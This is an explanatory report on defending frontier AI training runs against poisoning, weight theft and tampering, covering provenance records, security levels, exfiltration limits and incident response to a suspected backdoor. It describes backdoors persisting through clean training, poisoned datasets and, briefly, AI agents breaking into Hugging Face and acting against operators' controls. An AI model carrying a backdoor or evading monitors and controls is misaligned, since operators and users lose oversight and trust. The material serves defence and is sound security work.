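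Suppose a developer makes a signed record at each of three stages. Each record contains one fingerprint of that stage's main file and another of the whole previous record. The table shortens the fingerprints to four characters, but a common type of fingerprint has 64.

| Record | Fingerprint of the file | Fingerprint of the previous record | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dataset | 7c1e | None | Data lead and security officer |
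| 2. Pretrained weights | a83f | 52b0 | Training lead and security officer |
| 3. Final weights | e419 | 0d97 | Release lead and security officer |

Suppose an intruder replaces the pretrained weights with a poisoned set just before post-training. The post-training software calculates the file's fingerprint before loading it and gets 91c6. The fingerprint in record 2 is a83f, so the software stops. The intruder could change the record to 91c6, but its signatures would no longer be valid, and forging new ones would require both private keys. Changing record 2 after the final stage would also change that record's own fingerprint, which would no longer match the 0d97 in record 3.

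The same chain would not stop an attacker whose 250 poisoned documents were already in the dataset when the data lead signed it. The fingerprint 7c1e would match the poisoned dataset, so every later check would succeed and the developer would release a backdoored model with valid signatures. The records would still help afterwards, because investigators could trace the documents to their source and find which other models were trained on them.

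The records also don't cover what happens to the weights between one record and the next. The weights change at every step of training, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. An intruder who altered the training code on the machines could corrupt the weights before anyone signed them. To rule this out, an auditor would have to repeat part of the run and get exactly the same result, which is possible only if the developer has fixed the order of every calculation, as ByteDance does.

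Banerjee and Aarne suggest that full provenance might require saving the weights, gradients, settings and data batch at every step, but they say storage would be a serious problem. At about six terabytes per checkpoint, a run of a million steps would need six million terabytes for the checkpoints alone. A million 32-byte fingerprints would take only 32 megabytes, but an auditor can't reconstruct a model from its fingerprint. A practical compromise would be to fingerprint every step and keep full checkpoints at intervals.

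The NSA and its partners recommend many of the same tools. Besides signatures and records of origin, their 2025 information sheet *AI Data Security* recommends using reliable sources, checking data with hashes, and keeping a signed log of changes that users can add to but not delete from.

The sheet covers one kind of poisoning that hashes can stop. Some public datasets are lists of web links rather than copies of the pages, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its pages. If the people who compiled the list published a hash of each page, anyone who downloaded the data later would notice the change. Hashes would not help if the page was already malicious when they added it.

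For models and software from outside suppliers, the agencies' 2024 sheet *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends checking the origin and integrity of every component with signatures and hashes, and inspecting imported models in a separate, secure environment before use. These precautions would expose a model altered after its developer signed it, but the buyer would still have to trust the developer's account of the training data.

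## How can theft of weights and training methods be prevented or noticed?

To prevent theft of weights or training methods, a developer has to control who can reach them and how they could get out. The controls that work for weights often do little to protect training methods. Signed records can show that someone has altered a checkpoint, but they don't prevent or reveal copying, because copying leaves the file and its signature unchanged.

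### A large file and a short description

The weights are slow to steal because the file is so large. The time needed to send a file is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A written description of a training method might take up 50 kilobytes, or about 8,000 words.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
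|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Weights compressed to half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| Description of a method | 50 kilobytes | 0.0004 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

The compressed version is realistic because developers often store weights in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. A thief could do the same and accept some loss of quality.

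Limiting the outgoing connection to 10 megabits per second gives a security team days rather than hours to notice that weights are being stolen. No usable limit would give the team that much time to notice the theft of a training method. To make the 50-kilobyte document take 18.5 days to send, the developer would have to slow the connection to one bit every four seconds.

A training method may leak without any network connection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organization RAND, points out that methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable methods are also among the shortest to describe. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a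 conversation at a party.

The two kinds of theft also help a rival in different ways. Stolen weights are immediately useful to anyone with enough chips to run them. A stolen method helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to train a model, but it can improve every model they train afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power for the same result, and theft could close that gap.

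### RAND's five security levels

Security specialists usually rate a developer's defences on a scale from 1 to 5, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a system should withstand. The table uses the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
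|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
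| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says that a system at any of the first four levels "can likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to stop, but claims only that a level 5 system could plausibly stop most of its attackers. The controls RAND lists for each level are experts' estimates of the minimum, and reaching a level does not certify that a system is secure.

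The scale is less clear about insiders. It puts a disgruntled engineer at level 3, but one recruited by a foreign intelligence service combines an insider's access with the resources of level 4 or 5. The scale's budgets may also be going out of date. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the US think tank IFP, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, $10,000 will buy a more dangerous attack than it did in 2024.

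Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five attackers in a separate scale for protecting training methods. A company that thought its weights were the more likely target could therefore aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods.

### Keeping the weights in one place

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a design for level 5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

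The simplest control is to keep fewer copies of the weights. RAND's level 2 benchmark already requires weights to stay on servers, but in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the task force said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept them on their laptops. Removing those copies prevents thieves from taking weights off a stolen or hacked laptop, though it is less convenient for researchers. The servers remain exposed, as do the many checkpoints saved during a long run.

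A developer can also let people use a model without letting them read its weights. In the draft standard, the weights stay inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network that runs only programs that have been tested and signed. Most researchers send requests to the model from outside and receive its output. Those who train the model or study its internal workings need closer access, but they still cannot type commands directly into the enclave.

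This would stop an intruder with a researcher's password from simply copying the file. It would also slow down training, because every new piece of code would need testing and a signature first. ByteDance's engineers restarted one large run about once a day to change code or data. An attacker might still leak the weights by combining several approved programs that are harmless on their own. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

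### Limiting outgoing traffic

The draft standard therefore adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Because hardware enforces the limit, it works even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft. It helps against outside hackers and against insiders who try to send the file over the network.

The limit is practical only if the weights are much larger than the output researchers need. At about four bytes per token, a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens every second, which is ample for many research teams. If a thief hid the weights in this traffic and used only a tenth of the connection to avoid attention, the 2-terabyte file would take 185 days to transfer, and a newer model might have replaced the stolen one by then.

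The draft leaves each company to set the limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Guo and Tomlinson also mention limits on incoming and outgoing traffic for some high-security data centres, but give no figure. A developer could lower the limit further by processing results inside the enclave and sending out only summaries.

Limiting outbound bandwidth would mainly hinder training across several sites. At full precision, one set of gradients for a trillion-weight model is as large as the weights themselves, so a link fast enough to send the gradients at every step could send the weights to a thief in the time it takes to send one set of gradients. Compressing the gradients would reduce the problem, but the link would still have to be fast.

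Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each enclave in a single building and using encrypted drives to move anything over the limit. They admit that this may make training across sites impossible. They suggest, as an idea they call speculative, that each site could run reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients by drive once a day.

A traffic limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so it has to be combined with locked racks, a ban on personal storage devices and checks on the drives that staff legitimately move.

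### Encrypting the weights while chips use them

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or on its way across a network, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing does this inside a protected part of the processor that the operating system and the data centre's staff cannot read. In outline, it works like this:

1. When the chip starts, it records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
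2. The owner of the weights checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the owner releases the key to the weights.
4. The chip blocks access from the rest of the machine, decrypts the weights and calculates with them.
5. It encrypts the results before it allows access again.

This defends against a dishonest cloud operator, or a hacker who has taken over the server's operating system. It could also stop one customer from reading data another has left behind. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a shared chip may expose remnants of sensitive data if nobody clears its memory properly between jobs.

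An Anthropic white paper on confidential inference, meaning the protected use of a finished model, describes two ways to extend this protection to AI chips. The chip can have its own protected area, or the server's main processor can extend its protected area to the chip. The second option requires trusting more of the system. Thiergart and colleagues say that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for memory isolation and for checking code. They add that commercial security claims for such chips exclude physical attacks, so a technician with the right equipment might still reach the weights.

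The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among their proposals and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Developers cannot quickly add either one to chips they already own, because new hardware security features take years to develop. Researchers would probably find debugging harder, because they could no longer freely inspect the memory of a malfunctioning machine. The chip will still run a malicious program if someone gets it onto the approved list.

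### Requiring a second person

Two-person approval is meant to stop a single dishonest employee, or a hacker who has stolen one employee's credentials. Suppose 50 people can authorize a transfer of the weights, and each has a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for an attacker. If one person's approval is enough, the chance that the attacker has what they need is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

If the transfer needs two people, the attacker must have recruited at least two of the 50, which has a probability of about 0.09. With only ten people on the list, the probability falls to about 0.004. Most of the benefit therefore comes from combining the two-person rule with a short list.

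The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's loyalty is independent of the others', but an intelligence service that has recruited one engineer can ask that engineer which colleague to approach next. The rule also fails if the second person approves requests without reading them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. They would also require one of the two to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

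Requiring two people for an action delays researchers, especially at night or during a breakdown. A developer can reduce the delay by limiting the requirement to a few dangerous actions, such as exporting weights or changing the list of approved programs. Guo and Tomlinson similarly recommend human approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production.

### Separate networks and vetted staff

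At level 5, the whole network for developing models has no connection to the outside world. Every machine and desk that can reach it is in a room that meets US intelligence standards for handling secret material. In the draft standard, these rooms have solid barriers on all sides, shielding against radio signals that could give away data, and interlocking doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. The draft also bans microphones, cameras and wireless devices from the rooms, which would cover a hidden recorder like the one at OpenAI.

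A remote hacker would have no direct route into such a network. But researchers would have to work in these rooms on machines without internet access, and training data would have to be held in a separate area for screening. Screening would not catch every poisoned document, so an attacker could still get in through the training data.

Links between sites are another weak point. The draft requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether even this would be enough against a state.

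The sealed network also cannot run a public product. A developer that sells access to a model must keep a copy of the weights on machines that serve customers over the internet, and those machines need their own defences. The draft is designed mainly for a company whose most valuable models do AI research internally, and this gap matters less for such a company than for one that quickly releases its best model.

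Staff vetting is meant to keep out people who already work for an attacker or whom an attacker could easily pressure. The draft standard has five tiers of staff, with basic checks at the bottom and interviews with the employee and their referees at the top. Monitoring gets stricter with each tier, and people in the higher tiers remain under restrictions after they leave. Only people in the top tier may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times.

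A background check at hiring is a poor guide to what someone will do later. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload. Vetting also does not prevent honest employees from saying too much. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can match a government security clearance, and list this problem among their main unsolved questions.

### Protecting what people know

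Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal training methods. The six that were not on the 2024 list of ways to steal weights include drawing information out of employees in conversation, recruiting former staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These ratings are judgements, but they fit the public cases, in which insiders needed little technical skill.

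The report's main defence is compartmentalization, which gives each person only the part of the method they need. The engineers who prepare the data mixture, for example, might not see the code that coordinates the chips. An insider could then steal one part but not the whole method. The controls become much stricter at higher levels.

| Level | Examples of controls on methods | Effect on research |
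|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malware detection on important machines | Minimal |
| 2 | Sharing only with teams that need the work; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| 3 | Formal secrecy labels; no personal devices or removable drives; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
| 4 | Isolated networks; separate encryption for each compartment; soundproof rooms; limits on travel and publication | Major changes to how the organization works |
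| 5 | Nobody belongs to two top compartments; no remote work; possibly living quarters on site | Security comes first even when systems are down |

The strictest rules conflict with how AI researchers work. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, but the level 5 rule prevents anyone from working in more than one of the most secret areas. The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worth the cost. Most of those from the intelligence world considered physical protections, such as shielded rooms, essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or good value.

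How strictly a company protects a method should depend partly on how long the method will stay valuable. If competitors are likely to discover it within a few weeks, a travel ban would do more harm than good. Strict compartments make more sense for a method that could give its owner an advantage for several years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to each company.

### Noticing a stolen method

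Sending out a stolen method can take a fraction of a second, so the developer usually has to look for signs before or after the theft. Software can flag an employee who suddenly opens many documents from another team, or block a marked file from leaving the network. But Ding allegedly disguised his files before uploading them, and no software can detect what someone has memorized. At level 4, RAND also recommends compulsory holidays and job rotation, because whoever takes over the work may notice irregularities.

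A canary trap can help identify the source of a leak. The developer gives each person a slightly different version of a document, and if one version appears elsewhere, the differences show whose copy it was. Ten details with two variants each give 1,024 versions. The trap works only if the details survive when a thief rewrites the document or explains it aloud, so a false number in a training recipe is better than an unusual choice of words. But a false number could mislead the developer's own engineers.

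Access limits should also cover the company's AI tools. A coding assistant that can read every project may reveal one team's secrets to someone on another team who isn't allowed to open the files, so it should have no more access than the person using it.

### What developers have achieved so far

Outsiders cannot easily tell which level any developer has reached. The task force's leader said in the May 2025 talk that this information was not public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already have the measures for the lower levels, but they base this on impression rather than inspection.

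The draft level 5 standard is not evidence that anyone meets it. Its contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though the document cautions that they do not necessarily agree with all of it. MATS, a research training programme, says in a staff profile that the team is now building mock data centres in coordination with frontier developers. That work is still at the prototype stage. Anthropic's white paper likewise describes principles for a secure design but does not show that the company protects its training runs this way.

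An outside test would be much better evidence. An auditor could check how many people can read the weights, measure the actual limit on outgoing traffic, and try to smuggle out a dummy file as large as the weights. The developer might reasonably keep the details secret, since they would help an attacker, but it could publish the auditor's name, the date and the level tested.

There is no settled way to do such an audit. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked developing audit protocols seventh in importance, and specifications for the most demanding attack tests second in cost-effectiveness. Work on either could bring business to Irregular, where three of the paper's authors work, so RAND asked independent reviewers to check the paper for bias.

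NIST's draft on AI data centres could eventually provide part of a common standard. Guo and Tomlinson published it on 27 July 2026 and invited comments until 25 September. It covers computers, storage and networks, and leaves buildings, power, suppliers and staff to a related project. It recommends continuous checks on users and devices, hardware protection and extensive logging. It does not specify which level of attacker these measures would stop, so a developer could follow all of its advice and still not know whether it was ready for an attack by a state.

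Private companies do not have to follow the draft. The law firm Wiley points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that other voluntary NIST publications have become conditions of government contracts. If this draft did too, developers that sell to the government would have a stronger reason to let someone check their claims.

### Copying a model through its public interface

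A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through a method called distillation. The rival sends a large number of questions to the public model and trains its own model on the replies. This does not give the rival the weights or the training methods, and the imitation may be good at the tasks the rival asked about and poor at others.

A model's answers leave through the connection that every customer uses, so traffic limits around the weights don't stop a rival from collecting them. Suppose a rival wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. That is about 4 gigabytes of text, or 53 minutes of traffic at 10 megabits per second. Spread over 1,000 accounts and 30 days, the million questions come to about 33 per account per day, which a busy but honest customer might also ask.

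Guo and Tomlinson say that attackers may use legitimate requests to train an imitation of a model, citing cases that Anthropic has reported. As a first step, they recommend recording questions and answers so that the developer can look for suspicious patterns, such as a group of accounts that ask closely related questions or share a payment method. The developer could also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which would give an imitator less to learn from. These measures would leave honest customers with less privacy and less informative answers.

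Whether this is theft is open to dispute. Guo and Tomlinson call it "intellectual property theft", and the House bill's definition of theft includes unauthorized replication. But the developer still has its model, and the rival may have paid for every answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation among the ordinary ways to make models cheaper to run, and say that learning from reasoning models contributed to the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. US trade-secret law also generally permits reverse engineering a lawfully obtained product.

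Calling distillation theft is easier to justify when the rival opens accounts under false names or evades a ban, because the developer never agreed to that use. Even then, it resembles fraud or breach of contract more than the removal of a secret file. Signs of distillation appear in customer accounts and the questions they send, so the NSA would miss them if it studied only training clusters.

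## What should happen when interference with a run is suspected?

In a hypothetical case, a developer is 50 days into a 90-day run that costs $1 million a day. During a routine check, an engineer notices that the program feeding data to the machines differs from the version two colleagues approved and signed. Someone has added a few lines of code that occasionally replace a document with one from outside the approved dataset. The training loss has looked normal. The company must decide what to do with the run, and whom to tell, before it knows who changed the program or why. Most real cases would be harder because the evidence would be less clear than an altered file.

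### The first hours

The developer should start by saving evidence, because a training cluster destroys much of it in normal operation. The software often restarts a failed machine, which wipes any malicious program that existed only in memory. Storage systems delete old checkpoints to free space. Engineers should suspend both routines, copy the memory of the suspect machines, and store the copies where the cluster's usual administrators can't change them.

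Engineers can't keep every checkpoint. At six terabytes each, checkpoints saved every half hour would add up to 8,640 terabytes in 30 days, while one a day would take 180. To replay part of the run, engineers also need records of the data order and random settings, but these take up far less space. Incidents involving other AI systems can also be hard to reproduce, because a system may give different outputs under similar conditions. Experts raised this problem at a NIST workshop in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

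Only a few people should know about the suspicion at first, and they should avoid the company's normal email and chat, which an intruder may be reading. The culprit may instead be a colleague. Tian's former teammates at ByteDance allege that he attended the meetings where they discussed the failures he was causing.

### Whether to pause

Computing costs alone give the company no reason to pause the run. Suppose the investigation takes five days. Pausing would cost the company $5 million in idle chips, whatever the investigators find. Continuing would cost nothing if the model turns out to be clean, and the same $5 million if it turns out to be compromised, because the company would have to discard five more days of work.

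The developer should pause the run unless it is confident that it has shut the intruder out, because an intruder who still has access could copy a checkpoint, delete logs or plant more documents. Pausing may warn the intruder, but large runs break down so often that the developer could plausibly blame a hardware fault.

### Dating the tampering

Investigators need to know when the intruder got in and when they first changed something that affects the model. In this example, the cluster records the fingerprint of every installed program once a day. The data program was correct in the record for day 20 and altered in the next one. Engineers can find the change quickly by checking the middle of the 50 daily records, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes at most six checks, because 2⁶ is 64.

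This shortcut works only if the altered file stayed in place. An intruder who restored the original after each attack could mislead the search. Investigators should also compare file dates with records on systems the intruder could not reach, because an administrator can change the dates.

Suppose the login records then show that the intruder first used a stolen password on day 12. Investigators find no sign of tampering between days 12 and 20, but they may have missed it. Going back to day 12 would cost another $8 million. If a compromised model would cause $1 billion of harm, the extra step is worthwhile when the chance of harmful tampering in those eight days exceeds

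$8 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.8%

### Why removing the intruder does not repair the model

The developer can delete the added lines and change every password in a day, but the weights will still contain what the model learned from the planted documents. Further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor, because clean documents rarely contain its trigger and so do little to change how the model responds to it.

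Some forgetting still happens, because changes to the weights for other reasons can disturb the backdoor by accident. If clean training removed 2 per cent of the backdoor's remaining strength each day, the share left after 30 days would be

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

The 2 per cent is invented, and results from experiments on poisoned data conflict too much to give a reliable figure. Hubinger and others found that deliberately training the behaviour out can also fail.

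### Whether to go back to day 20

Returning to the checkpoint from day 20 means repeating 30 days of training, at a cost of $30 million. Suppose investigators put the chance that the model is compromised at 5 per cent. That may seem low when someone has plainly tampered with the program, but the planted documents could have been too few or too badly designed to work. Rollback is worth its cost if

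probability of compromise × harm from a compromised model > cost of rollback

so the harm would have to exceed

$30 million ÷ 0.05 = $600 million

A model that writes code for banks and government agencies could plausibly do that much damage, but a small research model probably could not.

This calculation leaves out the cost of a late release. If a month's delay also lost the company $100 million in revenue, the threshold would rise from $600 million to $2.6 billion. The calculation also assumes that rollback always works. With no lost revenue, but a one-in-five chance that the older checkpoint was compromised too or that the intruder would return, the threshold would be $750 million.

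Tests can change the 5 per cent. Suppose a search for backdoors would catch 60 per cent of them and never raise a false alarm. If it found nothing, the probability of compromise would fall to

(0.05 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.021

and the harm would have to exceed about $1.5 billion to justify rollback. This is only as reliable as the 60 per cent, which nobody has measured for a frontier model and a skilled attacker.

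A more serious omission is who would suffer the harm. Suppose a compromised model would do $1 billion of damage, of which $200 million would fall on the developer and the rest on its customers and the public. The developer's expected loss is $10 million, less than the $30 million cost of rollback, so it would save money by keeping the model. Society's expected loss is $50 million, so rollback is worthwhile overall. A government that wanted the developer to roll back might have to pay part of the cost or make the developer liable for more of the damage.

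The company could also keep the suspect model but limit the harm it could do, for example by confining it to isolated research. That would make sense for an experimental model but would defeat the purpose of one intended for millions of customers.

### Rebuilding and restarting

If the company chooses rollback, it has to clean the cluster before it loads the old checkpoint. A sensible order would be:

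1. Reinstall every machine from signed copies of its software. This includes the firmware of the management controllers, which can survive when engineers replace the operating system.
2. Change all passwords and keys, using machines that the intruder never reached.
3. Remove the planted documents. If some are already in the main dataset, the run would otherwise learn from them again.
4. Compare the fingerprint of the day-20 checkpoint with the signed record, then load it.
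5. Repeat the intruder's change on a test machine and confirm that the new controls catch it.
6. Have a senior executive accept the remaining risk in writing before training resumes.

When the repeated run reaches day 50, the developer can compare the clean model with the suspect one. If both were trained on the same data apart from the planted documents, differences in their behaviour might show what the attacker wanted. The comparison would be imperfect, because even a small change in the data eventually affects all the weights.

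### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It is the US government's most detailed advice on incidents during training, but it concerns a problem other than interference with a run. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST describes the document as progress on a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. The document is too narrow to satisfy section 6601, which is about foreign adversaries.

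The ten practices are voluntary and mainly concern AI agents that act without instruction. They followed several such incidents over the summer, including one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed action by one or more agents that compromises the operator's rules or controls. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If a foreign service plants a backdoor and the model later acts on it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the backdoor would not count as a control incident.

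Much of the advice would still help against a human intruder. The table's first two columns follow the National Law Review's summary, and the third applies the advice to a foreign attack.

| Practice | Main advice | Use against a foreign attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents minimal access and route traffic through a monitored gateway | Also slows a person with a stolen password |
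| 2. Readiness | Hold drills, use outside auditors, assess risks before a run | Useful if drills include theft and poisoning |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its supporting software, the machines and the network | Needs login and software-change records too |
| 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from logs and test the monitors with attacks | An intruder may also alter logs |
| 5. Evidence | Save weights, checkpoints, environments and time-stamped logs | Carries over, with training data added |
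| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected agents, revoke credentials, remove hidden ways back in | Must also shut out the person |
| 7. Recovery | Rebuild from verified baselines and test controls before restarting | Carries over once investigators have dated the tampering |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify those whose systems the agent compromised and share timelines | Applies to suppliers and customers |
| 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily | Carries over |
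| 10. Public | Publish information where appropriate | May conflict with a secret investigation |

The practice on recovery is the most useful for the developer in the example. Under it, a developer should rebuild from verified copies of the weights, supporting code, software images and tool settings, and replay the incident to check that the stronger controls would have caught it. Step 5 above is a version of this replay for a human intruder. The Vanguard USA adds that organizations should resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

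The same practice includes "training-safe recovery", which means choosing a repair that doesn't reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect. The agencies wrote this for agents that misbehave during training, but it applies equally to a planted backdoor. If a developer trained the model to ignore one known trigger, similar triggers might still work, and the developer might lose its best means of finding them.

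The list does not cover how to date a human intruder's tampering, search the weights for a backdoor, or decide how far to roll back. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the recommended monitoring also omits identity records, such as access tokens and the accounts that software uses. Mitiga sells security services, but the objection is sound, because investigators in the ByteDance case needed login records to connect a suspect with the altered file.

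In *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, Raunak and Cihon (2026) divide incidents into "AI under attack" and "misuse or malfunction". They put model theft, data poisoning and supply-chain compromise in the first group and propose updating NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance to cover them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering guidance on cybersecurity incidents involving AI (Part A), as well as new advice on logging, provenance and forensic evidence. Until that guidance appears, a developer has to combine the October practices with ordinary advice on computer intrusions.

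### Who has to be told

A developer may have no legal duty to tell the federal government that someone has tampered with a training run. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. Other reporting duties depend on whether the company has defence contracts, sells shares to the public or operates in certain states.

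| Recipient | Who has to report | Time limit | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Larger companies in 16 critical sectors | 72 hours | Final rule under White House review |
| Defense Department | Cleared defence contractors | 72 hours | In force |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Listed companies, for material incidents | Four business days | In force |
| California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | In force, but only for narrowly defined incidents |
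| New York | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

The first row comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for completing them. It sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*.

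Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so a large AI developer would probably be on the list. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. A company would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and could add details later. In the example, the altered program might justify that belief on day 50. The report would then be due by day 53, long before anyone knew whether the model had a backdoor.

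The reporting duties for defence contractors and listed companies already apply, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. A defence contractor would probably have to report tampering with a commercial training cluster only if it affected systems or information that its contract protects. A listed company has four days to report from when it decides that an incident is material, meaning important to investors. It might not decide that about a possible backdoor in an unreleased model for weeks. A Senate bill would give the Pentagon's big AI suppliers 72 hours to report, according to The Vanguard USA.

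California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) is the state law most relevant to suspected interference with a training run, but it probably would not apply. It counts unauthorized access to model weights, or changing or copying them, as a reportable incident only if death or bodily injury results, so a government could steal a complete model without triggering that clause.

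Most reports about an attack on a training run would therefore be voluntary. CISA's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) explains how companies can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners. JCDC stands for Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry. The playbook's definition of an incident covers anything that actually or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, so the altered data program would qualify immediately.

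The playbook grew out of two exercises in 2024. SecurityWeek reports that the first brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. They rehearsed incidents serious enough to disrupt a system's behaviour and require intervention. A dormant backdoor disrupts nothing until someone uses the trigger, so it would be useful for participants in a future exercise to decide whether to discard a model that still seems to work.

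CISA updated its reporting form in November 2026 and now asks whether an incident involved malware, hacking, social engineering or an insider. Mascellino reports that the agency hopes to connect attacks that look unrelated. This could help if two developers each found the same unexplained change in a shared software library, because either company alone might treat the change as a mistake.

The legal protection for such sharing is unreliable. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies privacy and liability protections when they share information about cyber threats, but it has lapsed twice since autumn 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House's version of the annual defence act would extend the law through 2035, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses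 Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate version was stuck when the industry coalition wrote on 1 November. A company's lawyers may advise against a voluntary report if the protections could lapse within weeks.

Under the October practices, companies should also share AI-specific details with the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. The NSA could then check whether the intruder's methods match those of a foreign intelligence service it already watches. Companies should also warn outside victims promptly, which AI developers have not always done. The TechRadar article says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach involving one of its agents, and Google took about four months to confirm another.

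A report to CISA does not replace a call to the FBI. A 2016 presidential directive made the FBI the lead agency for investigating the people behind a significant cyber incident, while the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, leads in helping victims protect their systems. Unlike the developer, the FBI can obtain warrants for a suspect's home and private accounts, as it did in the Ding case. The FBI's interests may differ from the developer's, though. Agents might want to leave the intruder's access open for a few days to find out who is using it, but every extra day puts the weights at risk.

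### What the government can do about the attacker

The developer is responsible for shutting out the intruder and restoring the run. It can't lawfully break into the attacker's computers to delete stolen weights, because US computer-crime law has no general exception for victims. Only the government can use the following responses.

| Response | Who acts | What it requires | What it could achieve |
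|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Intelligence agencies and the FBI | Enough evidence to name a state with stated confidence | Warns other developers and supports further action |
| Indictment | Justice Department | Evidence that a grand jury accepts; proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction | Makes travel risky for suspects; a trial if police can arrest them |
| Sanctions | Treasury and State Departments | A legal basis, without criminal proof | Cuts targets off from US property and business |
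| Counter-operation | US Cyber Command or another authorized agency | Legal authority and a suitable target | Disrupts the attacker's computers |

None of these would make the suspect model safe to use, so the developer should not wait for them before deciding whether to roll back. It may have to decide within days, while public attribution often takes months and an indictment can take longer. A secret intelligence finding could arrive sooner and change the decision, for instance by raising the estimated chance of compromise above 5 per cent.

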